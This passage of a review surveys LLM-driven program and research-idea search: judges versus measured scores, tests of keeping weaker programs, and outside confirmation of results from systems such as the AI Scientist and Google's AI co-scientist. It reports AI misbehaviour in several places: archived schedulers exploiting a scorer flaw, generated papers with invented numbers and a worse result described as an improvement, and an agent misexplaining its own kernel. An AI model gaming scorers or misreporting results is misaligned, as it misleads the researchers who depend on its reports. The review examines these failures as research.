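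Suppose 20% of proposals are worthless copies. A judge that assesses every proposal and catches all the copies saves one run for every five calls, so it reduces the total cost only if a run costs more than five calls. Now suppose a cheap filter first flags 25% of the proposals, including all the copies. The judge assesses only those and confirms four out of five as copies, so a run needs to cost only more than 1.25 calls for the judge to reduce the total cost. This calculation leaves out the harm from rejecting a good program, which could outweigh the savings.

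Judging proposals before testing them makes most sense when each test takes a lot of time or compute. In one experiment, Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design part of the training method for a language model, and testing each proposal meant training a model with 556 million parameters. In OMNI-EPIC, each task that passed the judge needed about an hour of training, and the generated success check could still be wrong.

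When tests are quick, it is often better to run a program first and then compare its behavior with that of earlier programs. The archive of codes and the kernel measurements both work this way, so new wording can't be mistaken for a new result. Evaluating a code takes seconds, while a model takes minutes to propose a program, so the judge in the code search can save little evaluation time. It can still save the time that a program would spend searching through candidate codes.

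Measured scores need checking too when they depend partly on luck. Gideoni and colleagues compared methods for designing systems that answer competition mathematics questions with repeated calls to a small language model. Each search selected the design with the highest accuracy on a small set of questions. When they tested these designs on another year's questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for a simple majority vote over several answers. The new questions were probably harder, which would explain the majority vote's smaller drop, but the searches had also picked designs that scored well partly by luck. They recommend giving every design a quick test and only the best fifth a longer one, which they estimate would cost half as much as giving every design the longer test.

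A deliberately loose test can also be useful early in a search. In the main circle-packing run, the scorer tolerated errors of up to one millionth. Lange and colleagues then reduced each radius by 0.00000001, and the packing passed an exact check with radii totaling 2.6359828. A separate search that applied the exact rule from the start needed more attempts and reached 2.6359777.

A held-out test must be run after the search is finished, because a search that repeatedly uses the test to select candidates turns it into another practice task. Suwandi and colleagues used kernels to predict levels of several greenhouse gases. One kernel did best on the test data for sulphur hexafluoride, but it did worse on every test for two other gases than the kernel the system had chosen using its validation tasks. Selecting on the sulphur hexafluoride test results would therefore have produced a worse kernel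 for those two gases.

### Which problem to pose

An exact scorer measures progress on a problem someone has already chosen and defined. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that ShinkaEvolve needs human experts to write the objective and the scoring program, and works only where success can be expressed as a number. They suggest having language models define tasks in future.

The choice of problem can matter more than the search. One of Gideoni and colleagues' problems was to lower a bound in a mathematical inequality. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. This second improvement was nearly 20 times as large as the first.

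The hints in a prompt also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt gives the best known total, suggests where to put larger and smaller circles, and names suitable optimisation software. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three when they removed most of the hints.

The code search also relied on people for much of the judgment about which codes were worth looking for, while the language model did the detailed search. Seddas and colleagues noticed that for k = 21, the record d stayed at 64 for every length from 165 to 173, which suggested that nobody had made good use of the extra bits. They also knew from algebra that 21 was a natural dimension for a highly structured code of length 170, so they proposed starting there. Five of the seven record codes grew out of codes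 of this kind, and a sixth followed a similar suggestion for length 189. The programs could also call 87 hand-written routines.

### Does a high score mean a new idea?

A program can score better without containing much that is new. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to improve existing solutions to ten programming-contest problems. Scores rose by about 2.3% on average, and on one problem the solution would have moved from fifth place to second. Yet the programs generally stayed close to the algorithms they started from. The circle-packing program combines a spiral starting arrangement with two established optimisation methods. Its score measures how well this combination works, but not whether it counts as a new idea.

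Researchers also can't rely on the generator's own explanation. One agent described its forecasting kernel as modelling an annual cycle. Suwandi and colleagues examined the finished kernel and found that its waves were 7 to 47 times as long as the entire record, so within the data they acted as slow trends. The kernel predicted well, but for a different reason from the one the agent gave.

Another of their kernels used a more distinctive idea, treating points on opposite sides of the middle of the range as related. It beat every standard kernel in the original tests, but on a broader set of 88 test problems it beat a standard kernel on only 44. It beat it on 16 of the 20 problems that were almost symmetrical about the middle, which suggests that the idea is useful for symmetrical problems but not as a general improvement. Examining the kernel also led the researchers to separate its two main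 parts and add them together, which lowered the prediction error by a further 5.7%.

A result can also be interesting without raising the score. For n = 50 and k = 25, the code search matched the record of d = 10. A single row of 25 bits determines the whole code it found, which makes the code easy for other researchers to reproduce and study, but the scoring rule gave no credit for this simplicity.

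## Whether keeping weaker programs leads to better ones

A search that keeps weaker candidates spends time and money on them in the hope that they will lead to better ones. Researchers can test whether they do when a program can score every candidate exactly. The stepping-stone hypothesis predicts that the best program in a search will descend from programs that were not the best at the time, and that a search that builds only on its current best program will do worse with the same time and money.

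It is easy to check whether a winning program descends from weaker ones, but such ancestry is little evidence by itself that keeping them helped. Suppose a search builds on its current best program 70% of the time and on a weaker one 30% of the time, and the choice makes no difference to the offspring. After six choices of parent, the winner would still have at least one weaker ancestor 88% of the time, because the chance of choosing the best program six times in a row is 0.7⁶, or 12%. An ancestor may also have scored badly only through bad luck in testing, and the search might have reached an equally good program by another route. To find out whether weaker ancestors matter, researchers have to run the search without letting it build on weaker programs and compare the results.

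### Breeding the same pictures again

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, did something close to this when they evolved images towards six finished Picbreeder images. They used Picbreeder's own networks and algorithm, but enlarged the population from 15 to 150 and allowed up to 30,000 generations, with 20 runs per target. Candidates scored higher the more closely they matched the target in brightness and in the changes in brightness between neighbouring points.

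| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs | Average generations when successful | Connections in original network | Connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

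The scoring formula could guide a search when few steps were needed. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and evolved only its five connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, in a median of 135 generations. The formula did poorly on the eye. The user who bred it started from shapes that looked nothing like an eye. Only one automatic run succeeded, and it went through images that did resemble the target but took 400 times as many generations as the user.

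The two searches had different tasks, however, because nobody on Picbreeder had to produce these particular pictures. Woolley and Stanley consider it virtually impossible for a person to breed the skull again from scratch. The failures are good evidence that resemblance to a target is a poor guide, but they don't show that a search without a target would have been better at reaching these six images. The networks' larger size is also hard to interpret, because the algorithm adds nodes and connections as it runs, so thousands of generations will tend to produce a bigger network whatever the search rewards.

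### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more direct test runs the same search with and without weaker parents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this in a search for better coding agents. Each agent is a Python program that gives a language model tools for reading, editing and running code. Agents improve by rewriting their own programs, while the language model stays the same. The search starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps.

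1. The system picks a parent from its archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, such as a tool that edits part of a file instead of replacing all of it.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks. Agents that can still edit code take 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest take a further 140.

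A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score, and no judge decides whether it is interesting. The system chooses parents by the same rule as ShinkaEvolve, favouring high scores and few offspring, except that 0.5 replaces the median score. An agent's score is the share of tasks it solves, and only working offspring count. An agent that solves half the tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth starts with 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, and the system is about equally likely to choose the weaker one if that one still has none.

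Over 80 iterations, the best agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The table compares the full system with three ablations.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
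| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always builds on the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated almost all the progress, but the version without it had to build on its newest agent even when that agent was worse than its parent, so one bad change held back all later agents. Storing only the best agent so far would have prevented this. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the system, removes the archive in the same way.

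The version that always builds on the best agent is a fairer test of the hypothesis. The full system beat it by 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, and ShinkaEvolve's comparison of parent-choice rules gave a similar result. These gaps are less certain than they look, because Zhang and colleagues give only one figure for each ablation, although they ran the full system three times on Polyglot (mean 40.7%, standard deviation 2.3 points). The Polyglot scores also come from the same 50 tasks that guided the search. On the whole benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7%, so about a third of its apparent gain disappeared. Chance doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

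The full system was also more expensive to run on SWE-bench, at about $22,000 compared with about $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the version with a fixed editor. Stronger agents take more tests, which probably explains some of the difference. Even so, $22,000 would have paid for two runs of either cheaper version, and the better result could have been used.

The best agent's ancestry fits the hypothesis. At iterations 4 and 56, agents in its line scored below their parents, yet a later descendant beat all its predecessors. A search that always built on the best agent so far would have abandoned both. But if an agent solves about 40% of 60 tasks, its score can have a standard error of up to 6 percentage points, so either drop could be due to chance.

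The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), is an attempt to measure an agent's value as a parent more directly. It guides its search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent together with its descendants. Clade productivity is closer to what the hypothesis is about than an agent's own score.

### How much one run can show

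Comparing search methods by a single run of each can misidentify the best one. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three program-search strategies 40 times each on five problems, with 200 proposals per run. On Cloudcast, a problem about sending data cheaply to many destinations, a strategy called EvoX had the lowest expected score for a single run but the highest expected score for the best of 40 runs. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, went from second place to last. A strategy whose scores vary widely between runs can do badly on average and still benefit most from many attempts.

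The best way to divide a budget also varied. With about 800 proposals for a server-scheduling problem, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 proposals, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. All three strategies use an archive, so these results do not show whether keeping weaker programs helps. But they suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment needs repeated runs before anyone can rely on its 10-point gap.

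### Archive search and independent sampling at equal cost

Comparing strategies by number of proposals also hides an advantage for archive search, which uses more tokens per proposal. Its prompts include the current program and part of the archive, and they grow during the run. In a second analysis of the same strategies and problems, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that each archive-search proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent attempt, prompted with only the problem description, used between 4,000 and 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of proposals therefore gives archive search nearly six times as many tokens.

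The next table gives the best score from archive search divided by the best from independent attempts when both use the same number of tokens.

| Problem | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| Cloudcast | 1.05 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Server scheduling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

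The Heilbronn problem is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute the large advantage there to the fact that editing a good arrangement keeps improving it for a long time. Gideoni and colleagues report a consistent result on a Heilbronn problem, where independent attempts reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve reached 0.0356, and their own method, which shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs, reached 0.0365. Seeing earlier programs seems to have helped, even though many of them were weak.

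The small ratios understate what archive search can do. On circle packing, 4% is about 0.1 in the sum of the radii, while the best published results differ only in the fourth decimal place. The comparison also had to stop when the 8,000 independent attempts ran out. By then, the best scores from independent sampling had almost stopped rising, while the archive searches were still improving. However, independent sampling never builds on earlier programs, so the comparison measures the value of building on them but can't isolate the value of keeping weaker ones.

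A scoring error made archive search appear far better than independent attempts in one comparison. AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent attempt because it scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, and the scorer didn't check that all of them were scheduled. After Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all exploited this error. An archive can therefore fill up with programs that exploit the same mistake, whether a scorer or a judge made it.

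### What the scientific method added

Independent attempts also did well against agents that reason about their own experiments. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had agents write algorithms to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. In the full framework, an agent stated a hypothesis, predicted its score, wrote the code and compared the result with the prediction. Smith ran this loop and nine variations ten times each, and compared them with the best of 15 independent attempts by the same model. The score was AUROC, which here is the chance that a sequence containing a binding site ranks above one that doesn't.

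The best of 15 independent attempts averaged about 0.846, while the full framework averaged 0.794 after 15 rounds and used seven to eight times as many tokens. Seven of the ten loops failed to beat independent attempts made with the simpler of two prompts. The clear exception was the loop with the shortest prompt, which averaged 0.890. That prompt gave the agent little beyond the problem and its last attempt.

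On 53 data sets held back from the search, even that advantage disappeared. The best program from any loop scored 0.877, the best independent attempt 0.876, and the best program from the short-prompt loop 0.874. Searches that keep populations of programs scored close to this, with OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve both at 0.862 and ShinkaEvolve at up to 0.856. One modified CodeEvolve run reached 0.882, but no other run repeated this. Smith concludes that these searches mostly sample and recombine what the model learned in training. This is a reasonable reading, but the experiment covers only one problem and one model, GLM-4.7, and a problem like Heilbronn might reward longer searches.

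The held-out tests also suggest a different reason to keep programs with lower practice scores, which is that some of them already perform better on new data. In the population searches, programs from late in a run that scored almost perfectly on the practice data fell to about 0.6 on the held-out data or found no patterns. Lower-scoring programs from the middle of the same runs did well. The best independent attempt had a practice score of only 0.802. A search that kept only its top practice scorer would have lost such programs, whose value did not depend on being stepping stones to better ones.

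### Greedy runs that got stuck

Comparing archive search, which keeps weaker programs, with greedy search, which always builds on the best program so far, comes closest to testing the hypothesis. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) gave each method 512 calls to small open-weight models. With the same prompts, greedy search had a higher average score than OpenEvolve in seven of eight combinations of model and problem. With Qwen3-8B on circle packing, greedy search scored 0.999 and OpenEvolve 0.828, where 1 matches AlphaEvolve's result. Results were evenly split between greedy search and ShinkaEvolve, whose prompts contained extra hints.

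This conflicts with the Darwin Gödel Machine result, though the comparison somewhat favors greedy search. The greedy search figures appear to come from whichever way of dividing the 512 calls worked best, from many short attempts to one long chain of edits. For Llama 3.1 8B on circle packing, the best division was 512 independent attempts with no further editing. Xing and colleagues also used much smaller models and much simpler problems than the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did.

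Greedy runs with identical settings often ended with very different results, so Xing and colleagues read the programs to find out why. Three runs with Qwen3-8B illustrate what happened.

- On circle packing, one run arranged the circles in hand-written rows for 437 generations and reached 0.82. In the next generation, the model used a standard optimisation library, and the score jumped to 0.98. A luckier run had made the same switch at generation 13.
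- Another problem is to place 16 points so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible relative to the largest. One run settled on an optimisation program at generation 8, with a score of 0.67, and accepted nothing in the remaining 504 generations. Other runs placed the points on two rings, which needs no optimisation and scores 0.96.
- On the Heilbronn problem, one run stayed at 0.26 for 466 generations because its program kept placing points outside the triangle. A run that treated the triangle's edges as strict limits reached 0.95.

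The better approaches in these cases did not need a weaker ancestor, even though each run had settled on one approach too early. A program that used the optimisation library or the two rings would have beaten the stuck program at once, and greedy search would have accepted it. The runs stayed stuck because the model had not produced such a program. An archive of weaker programs could help by giving the model a different program to edit, but so could a fresh start.

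Spreading the calls over several runs helped. On the Heilbronn problem with Qwen3-8B, the average score was 0.678 for greedy search, 0.715 when ten parallel runs took turns, and 0.874 when an algorithm gave more calls to the runs that seemed promising. The last figure has a standard error of 0.17, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Parallel runs do keep programs that are not the best overall, since each run continues from its own best program. This allows a whole approach to improve without first having to beat the others.

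### Testing a judge's choice of stepping stones

These searches mostly chose parents by an exact score, and some ignored scores altogether. They test whether keeping an archive helps, but not whether a language-model judge can recognise a weak program that is likely to lead to better ones.

A direct test would start with pairs of programs that have nearly the same score, only one of which the judge rates as promising. Without matched scores, the judge could succeed by picking the better program. Each program would get the same number of tokens for producing descendants, and an exact scorer would compare the best descendants on new tests. A second test would run complete searches that differ only in how they choose parents: by the judge's ratings, at random, by a novelty formula, or by always taking the highest-scoring program. The random version is essential because varied parents also vary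 the prompts, which may help even if the parents aren't chosen well.

Such experiments would need many runs. Smith calculated that ten runs per version could reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more. Detecting two of the smaller differences in that study, 0.038 and 0.029, would have taken 27 and 45 runs per version. For stories and research ideas, people would have to rate the descendants without knowing which ancestors the judge had favoured.

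Intelligent Go-Explore provides the closest existing test. Its agents succeeded less often when they resumed from random situations than when they resumed from ones GPT-4 chose. But the experiment did not match situations by how close they were to the goal, so GPT-4 may have done well by picking ones that were nearly solved rather than by seeing promise in ones that looked poor.

In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), a judge influences the stepping stones less directly. The system breeds language models by merging existing ones and keeps models whose skills differ from those of stronger models. It measures those skills on generated tasks, and a judge admits a new task only if it is sufficiently different from the three most similar ones in the archive, so the judge helps determine which models survive as parents. The share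 of benchmark questions that at least one of eight evolved models answered correctly was about 2% higher on average than the share that a single general model answered correctly in at least one of eight attempts. The paper also compares the evolved models with hand-picked experts and larger models. All of these comparisons measure the whole system, so a version that admitted tasks at random would be needed to show what the judge contributed.

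## Results that people outside the search have confirmed

A search can pass all its designers' tests and still produce nothing that anyone else wants. Outside evidence can show that a result is correct, that it is new, or that other people have used it, but none of these guarantees the others. For example, a laboratory may confirm that a drug works when other laboratories already knew that, and a theorem may be new and correct without anyone ever reading it.

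*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends reporting correctness and novelty separately, along with how much of the work people did. It also calls for prospective tests, in which a system answers before the correct answer is public, as in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that researchers have not yet released. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes ideas that a judge considers novel from ideas that have also passed an outside test. It finds that few idea-generating systems reach such a test.

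### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In Si and colleagues' first study, reviewers rated Claude's research proposals as more novel than those of human experts, but nobody had carried out any of the proposals. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one a proposal written by either an expert or the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

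Ratings of the generated ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The generated ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas now scored higher on many of the measures. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence for the larger fall, because 43 projects are too few to establish small differences. Random assignment matters because researchers who chose their own projects might have worked harder on the ones they liked.

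The first ratings came from human experts, so a model that imitated those experts perfectly would have made the same mistake. Agreeing more closely with people's opinions of proposals therefore does not make a judge better at predicting which proposals will work. The later ratings are also opinions, but of papers that report results.

### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with several universities, automates the whole process from idea to review. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which works in six steps.

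1. People supply a working program for a small machine-learning experiment and one or two sample ideas.
2. A language model proposes new ideas one after another, with the archive of earlier ideas in its prompt. It rates each of its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.
3. The model searches a database of scientific papers and discards ideas that it judges too similar to existing work.
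4. A coding assistant changes the program and runs up to five rounds of experiments.
5. The system writes a paper from its notes and plots.
6. A reviewer based on GPT-4o scores the paper by the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Lu and colleagues ran four language models on three topics. The 12 archives held 616 ideas, including the samples. The models judged 515 to be novel, and the system completed 290 papers. The highest average score for a run was 4.05, and the highest for a single paper was 6, about the average for papers that NeurIPS accepts.

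The system is also designed to add each paper's review to the archive, so that later ideas can build on earlier findings. To save time, Lu and colleagues generated all the ideas without waiting for the reviews, so the archive helped the model vary its ideas, but no experimental result influenced what it proposed next. In the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, still describes discoveries that build on the system's earlier ones as a topic for further research.

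One of the papers reports a real measured improvement but gives a doubtful explanation for it. The model generated the idea of splitting a generative network into two branches, one for overall structure and one for fine detail, and rated it 9 for interestingness and 8 for novelty. On one data set, the error fell from 0.989 to 0.862, and Lu and colleagues confirmed that the paper's main figures matched the experimental records. On another, the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper described this as a 3.3% improvement.

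The code also contained a mistake that left the "detail" branch with no extra detail to work on. Lu and colleagues suspect that the network improved because its two halves learned to specialise, as in a mixture of experts, an established design. The automated reviewer recommended rejection but only partly identified these problems. Lu and colleagues advise readers to treat such papers as hints to follow up and not to take them at face value.

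### An independent test

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried the AI Scientist on their own field, recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. The goal was to reduce the energy that recommender systems use. They gave the AI Scientist two sample ideas, neither of which was new, and it generated ten more.

Its novelty check passed all 12 ideas, including both samples and micro-batching, a well-known training technique. The interestingness ratings seemed to have no effect on what the system did afterwards, so in practice the novelty check was the only judgment that could remove an idea. When Sternlicht and colleagues ran a later version of the checker with GPT-5.4, it was too strict instead.

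Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was meant to compare several settings of a method for testing models, but the code used the same setting every time. The system also didn't rerun the standard method for comparison, so the new method appeared more accurate than the standard one, although its design makes that impossible.

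The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but this is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because the reviewer missed the most serious errors. It also rejected nine of the ten human-written papers that Beel and colleagues gave it, including four of the five that a conference had accepted. The test was limited to one small data set, one topic and GPT-4o, and a third-year student prepared the starting program.

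### What passed peer review

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes a newer version that writes its own starting program and explores a tree of experiments. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising branch to continue from.

The developers submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were machine-generated, but not which ones. One of the system's papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the successful paper, but the developers withdrew it, as they had planned to do whatever the outcome.

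People picked the most promising outputs at every stage and checked that each paper fitted the workshop, that its code ran and implemented the idea, and that its formatting was correct. They did not edit the papers. Lu and colleagues point out that the same papers would have existed without this filtering, only among many others and at a higher total cost. Even so, the success rate of one in three applies only to papers that people had already selected.

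The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If three typical papers each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). The result therefore shows that the system can reach this workshop's standard, but not that it does so as reliably as the people who usually submit to it. In their own review, the developers also judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and that none was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

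Acceptance would also have been weak evidence that the finding was correct, because reviewers normally read a paper without rerunning its experiments. The best evidence of correctness is the developers' own inspection of the code. Since they withdrew the paper, the test could not show whether other researchers would find it useful.

The *Nature* paper relies on an automated reviewer for its broader claims, including the finding that newer language models produce better papers. On 2025 conference papers, which the reviewer's underlying model could not have seen in training, the reviewer's balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, which differed greatly here.

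| | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer | 52% | 17% |

The difference matters most when good papers are rare. If 10% of a system's papers deserve acceptance, then with the error rates in the table, about 24% of the papers that human reviewers accept would deserve it, compared with about 15% of those the automated reviewer accepts. An archive filled by the automated reviewer would contain more of the good papers, but also far more bad ones for later work to build on.

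### Hypotheses that went to the laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist leaves the experiments to people. A scientist states a goal, and several agents running on Google's Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise them, and combine or revise the best ones over hours or days. A tournament ranks the hypotheses by comparing them in pairs and giving each a rating similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. In chess, the expected share of wins for player A against player B is

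1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

A player rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. After each game, the winner gains points and the loser drops the same number, with larger changes for more surprising results. For a hypothesis, a high rating means that the judging model often picks it over its rivals, since the calculation doesn't use experimental results.

The system's best-known tests concern two diseases and a puzzle about bacteria. The newsletter article *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery* gives the numbers for the disease tests.

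| Problem | What the scientists received | What they selected | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia | 30 top-ranked proposals | 5 drugs | 3 killed leukaemia cells |
| Existing drugs for liver fibrosis | 15 top-ranked proposals | 3 drugs | 2 reduced fibrosis without general toxicity |
| How a piece of DNA spreads among bacteria | A ranked list of hypotheses | No selection needed | The top hypothesis matched an unpublished finding |

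The drug results are good evidence that the system can supply candidates worth testing. They do not show how much the ranking helped, because experts chose which drugs to test, all from near the top of the ranking. To measure how much the tournament helped, a laboratory would also have to test some low-ranked proposals without knowing their ratings.

In the fibrosis work, the Stanford researcher Gary Peltz tested the system's three drugs and two he had chosen himself on small lab-grown clusters of human liver tissue. Neither of his drugs worked. The comparison is striking but small. If exactly two of the five drugs were effective, dividing them at random would put both in the group of three 30% of the time.

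Sources disagree on whether the fibrosis finding was new. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* quotes Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, who says the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. Google DeepMind (2026) says only a handful of papers had linked one of them to liver fibrosis, and reports that another, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring. Both accounts can be right, because the system may have drawn attention to candidates that a specialist had overlooked, even though it did not discover that these drugs might help. Peltz says the published evidence was stronger for the two drugs he had picked himself.

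The bacterial puzzle was a cleaner test of correctness because the experiments were already complete. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that build their own virus-like shells and travel between bacteria in them. Viruses that infect bacteria usually attack only a narrow range of species, yet these pieces of DNA turn up in many. The team had found that the shells attach to tails from different viruses, which gives them access to different bacteria. According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the team had worked for more than ten years on how the DNA reaches so many species. When they asked the system before publishing their answer, its first suggestion was that the DNA takes tails from different viruses.

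The system could not have copied the finding from a paper, but its input included a large hint, a 2023 paper in which the same team reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The researchers had assumed that this happened only inside a single infected cell, and the system may have succeeded because it overlooked that assumption. Penadés says that everything needed for the answer was already in print, though scattered. Other AI systems failed to find the answer, some even when given the paper that described it. The hypothesis was correct and not yet published, but people had reached it first and had chosen the question knowing it had an interesting answer.

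### Later laboratory results

*Nature* published the co-scientist work in May 2026 together with a paper on Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Robin looked for treatments for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. According to a Nature Asia press release, its suggestions included a drug that nobody had proposed for the disease. This is a stronger claim to novelty than in the fibrosis case. Robin also suggested follow-up experiments on how the treatment might work, and these identified new potential drug targets. Nature Asia notes that the treatments still have to go through preclinical tests and clinical trials.

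Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, connected the co-scientist to a partly automated chemical reactor to find a safer way to make MXenes, a family of extremely thin materials. The system designed a recipe, and the reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to the target. A physical result like this could correct the model's judgment, which a tournament between hypotheses can't do. But the similarities don't yet prove that the material is an MXene or behaves like one.

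People set the goal in each of these projects, so the systems were choosing among possible answers to a worthwhile question. This is easier for a judge than deciding which questions are worthwhile.

### Simulations chosen by embeddings

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes ASAL, a system for exploring artificial life that comes closer to a search without a stated problem. ASAL uses CLIP, which produces embeddings of both images and text, instead of asking a model for an opinion. It can search for a simulation that matches a written description, a collection of simulations that differ from each other, or a single simulation that keeps changing.

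In the last case, ASAL takes pictures of the simulation at several times and finds how similar each one is to the most similar earlier picture. A simulation's score is

the average of (1 − similarity to the nearest earlier picture).

This is close to the formula for novelty search with a single neighbour, except that the distance is between embeddings. Comparing individual pixels would make every frame of random static count as new. Using embeddings can avoid this familiar failure, because CLIP probably gives all such frames similar embeddings.

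ASAL searched a family of simple grid worlds that includes Conway's Game of Life. Each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A rule specifies the next state of live and dead cells for each of the nine possible counts, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, rules. ASAL found some that appear open-ended, as the Game of Life does. It also found previously unseen patterns in Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life, and in Boids, a simulation of flocking.

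Anyone can rerun these simulations and see the same patterns, so there is little doubt that the results are correct. Their value is harder to establish. People have studied the Game of Life for decades, so a score that leads to similar rules evidently reflects something they care about. But the researchers themselves chose which simulations to present. A stronger test would be to give other researchers a mixture of ASAL's rules and randomly chosen ones, and see whether they pick ASAL's for further study.

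### Book ratings in QD-Rec

QD-Rec, the recommendation system from October 2026, appears to allow a direct comparison between human and model scores. For company acquisitions, marketing and research papers, GPT-5.6 rated each recommendation together with the reason for it. For children's books, the scores came from a real reader who had already rated every book in the pool from 1 to 5. The program hid these ratings from the language models.

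The full version of QD-Rec chooses which item to recommend next by adding two numbers, a prediction of its score and a bonus for being unlike the items already in the archive:

predicted score + (1 − similarity to the nearest archived item).

The real system varies its predictions at random to encourage exploration, but this example leaves that out. An item with a predicted score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.9 gets a final score of 0.7, while one with a predicted score of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.5 gets 0.9. The system would pick the second item, even though it predicts that the reader will like that item less.

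The full version usually had the highest average in GPT-5.6's scoring. For Disney acquisitions with Claude Sonnet 5 as the generator, it averaged 2.91 out of 10, compared with 2.40 for the simplest version. The readers' ratings showed no such advantage. Across two readers and two generators, every version averaged between 4.08 and 4.19 stars. For one reader of picture books, the full version averaged 4.12 and the simplest version 4.19.

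The two kinds of score measure different things, so the difference between them does not show that GPT-5.6 was wrong. The stars are ratings of the book, and as Ishida and colleagues point out, rewriting the reason for recommending it cannot change them. The readers never saw the generated reasons, which are the open-ended part of QD-Rec. The ratings also guided the search, so they were not a separate test of its results.

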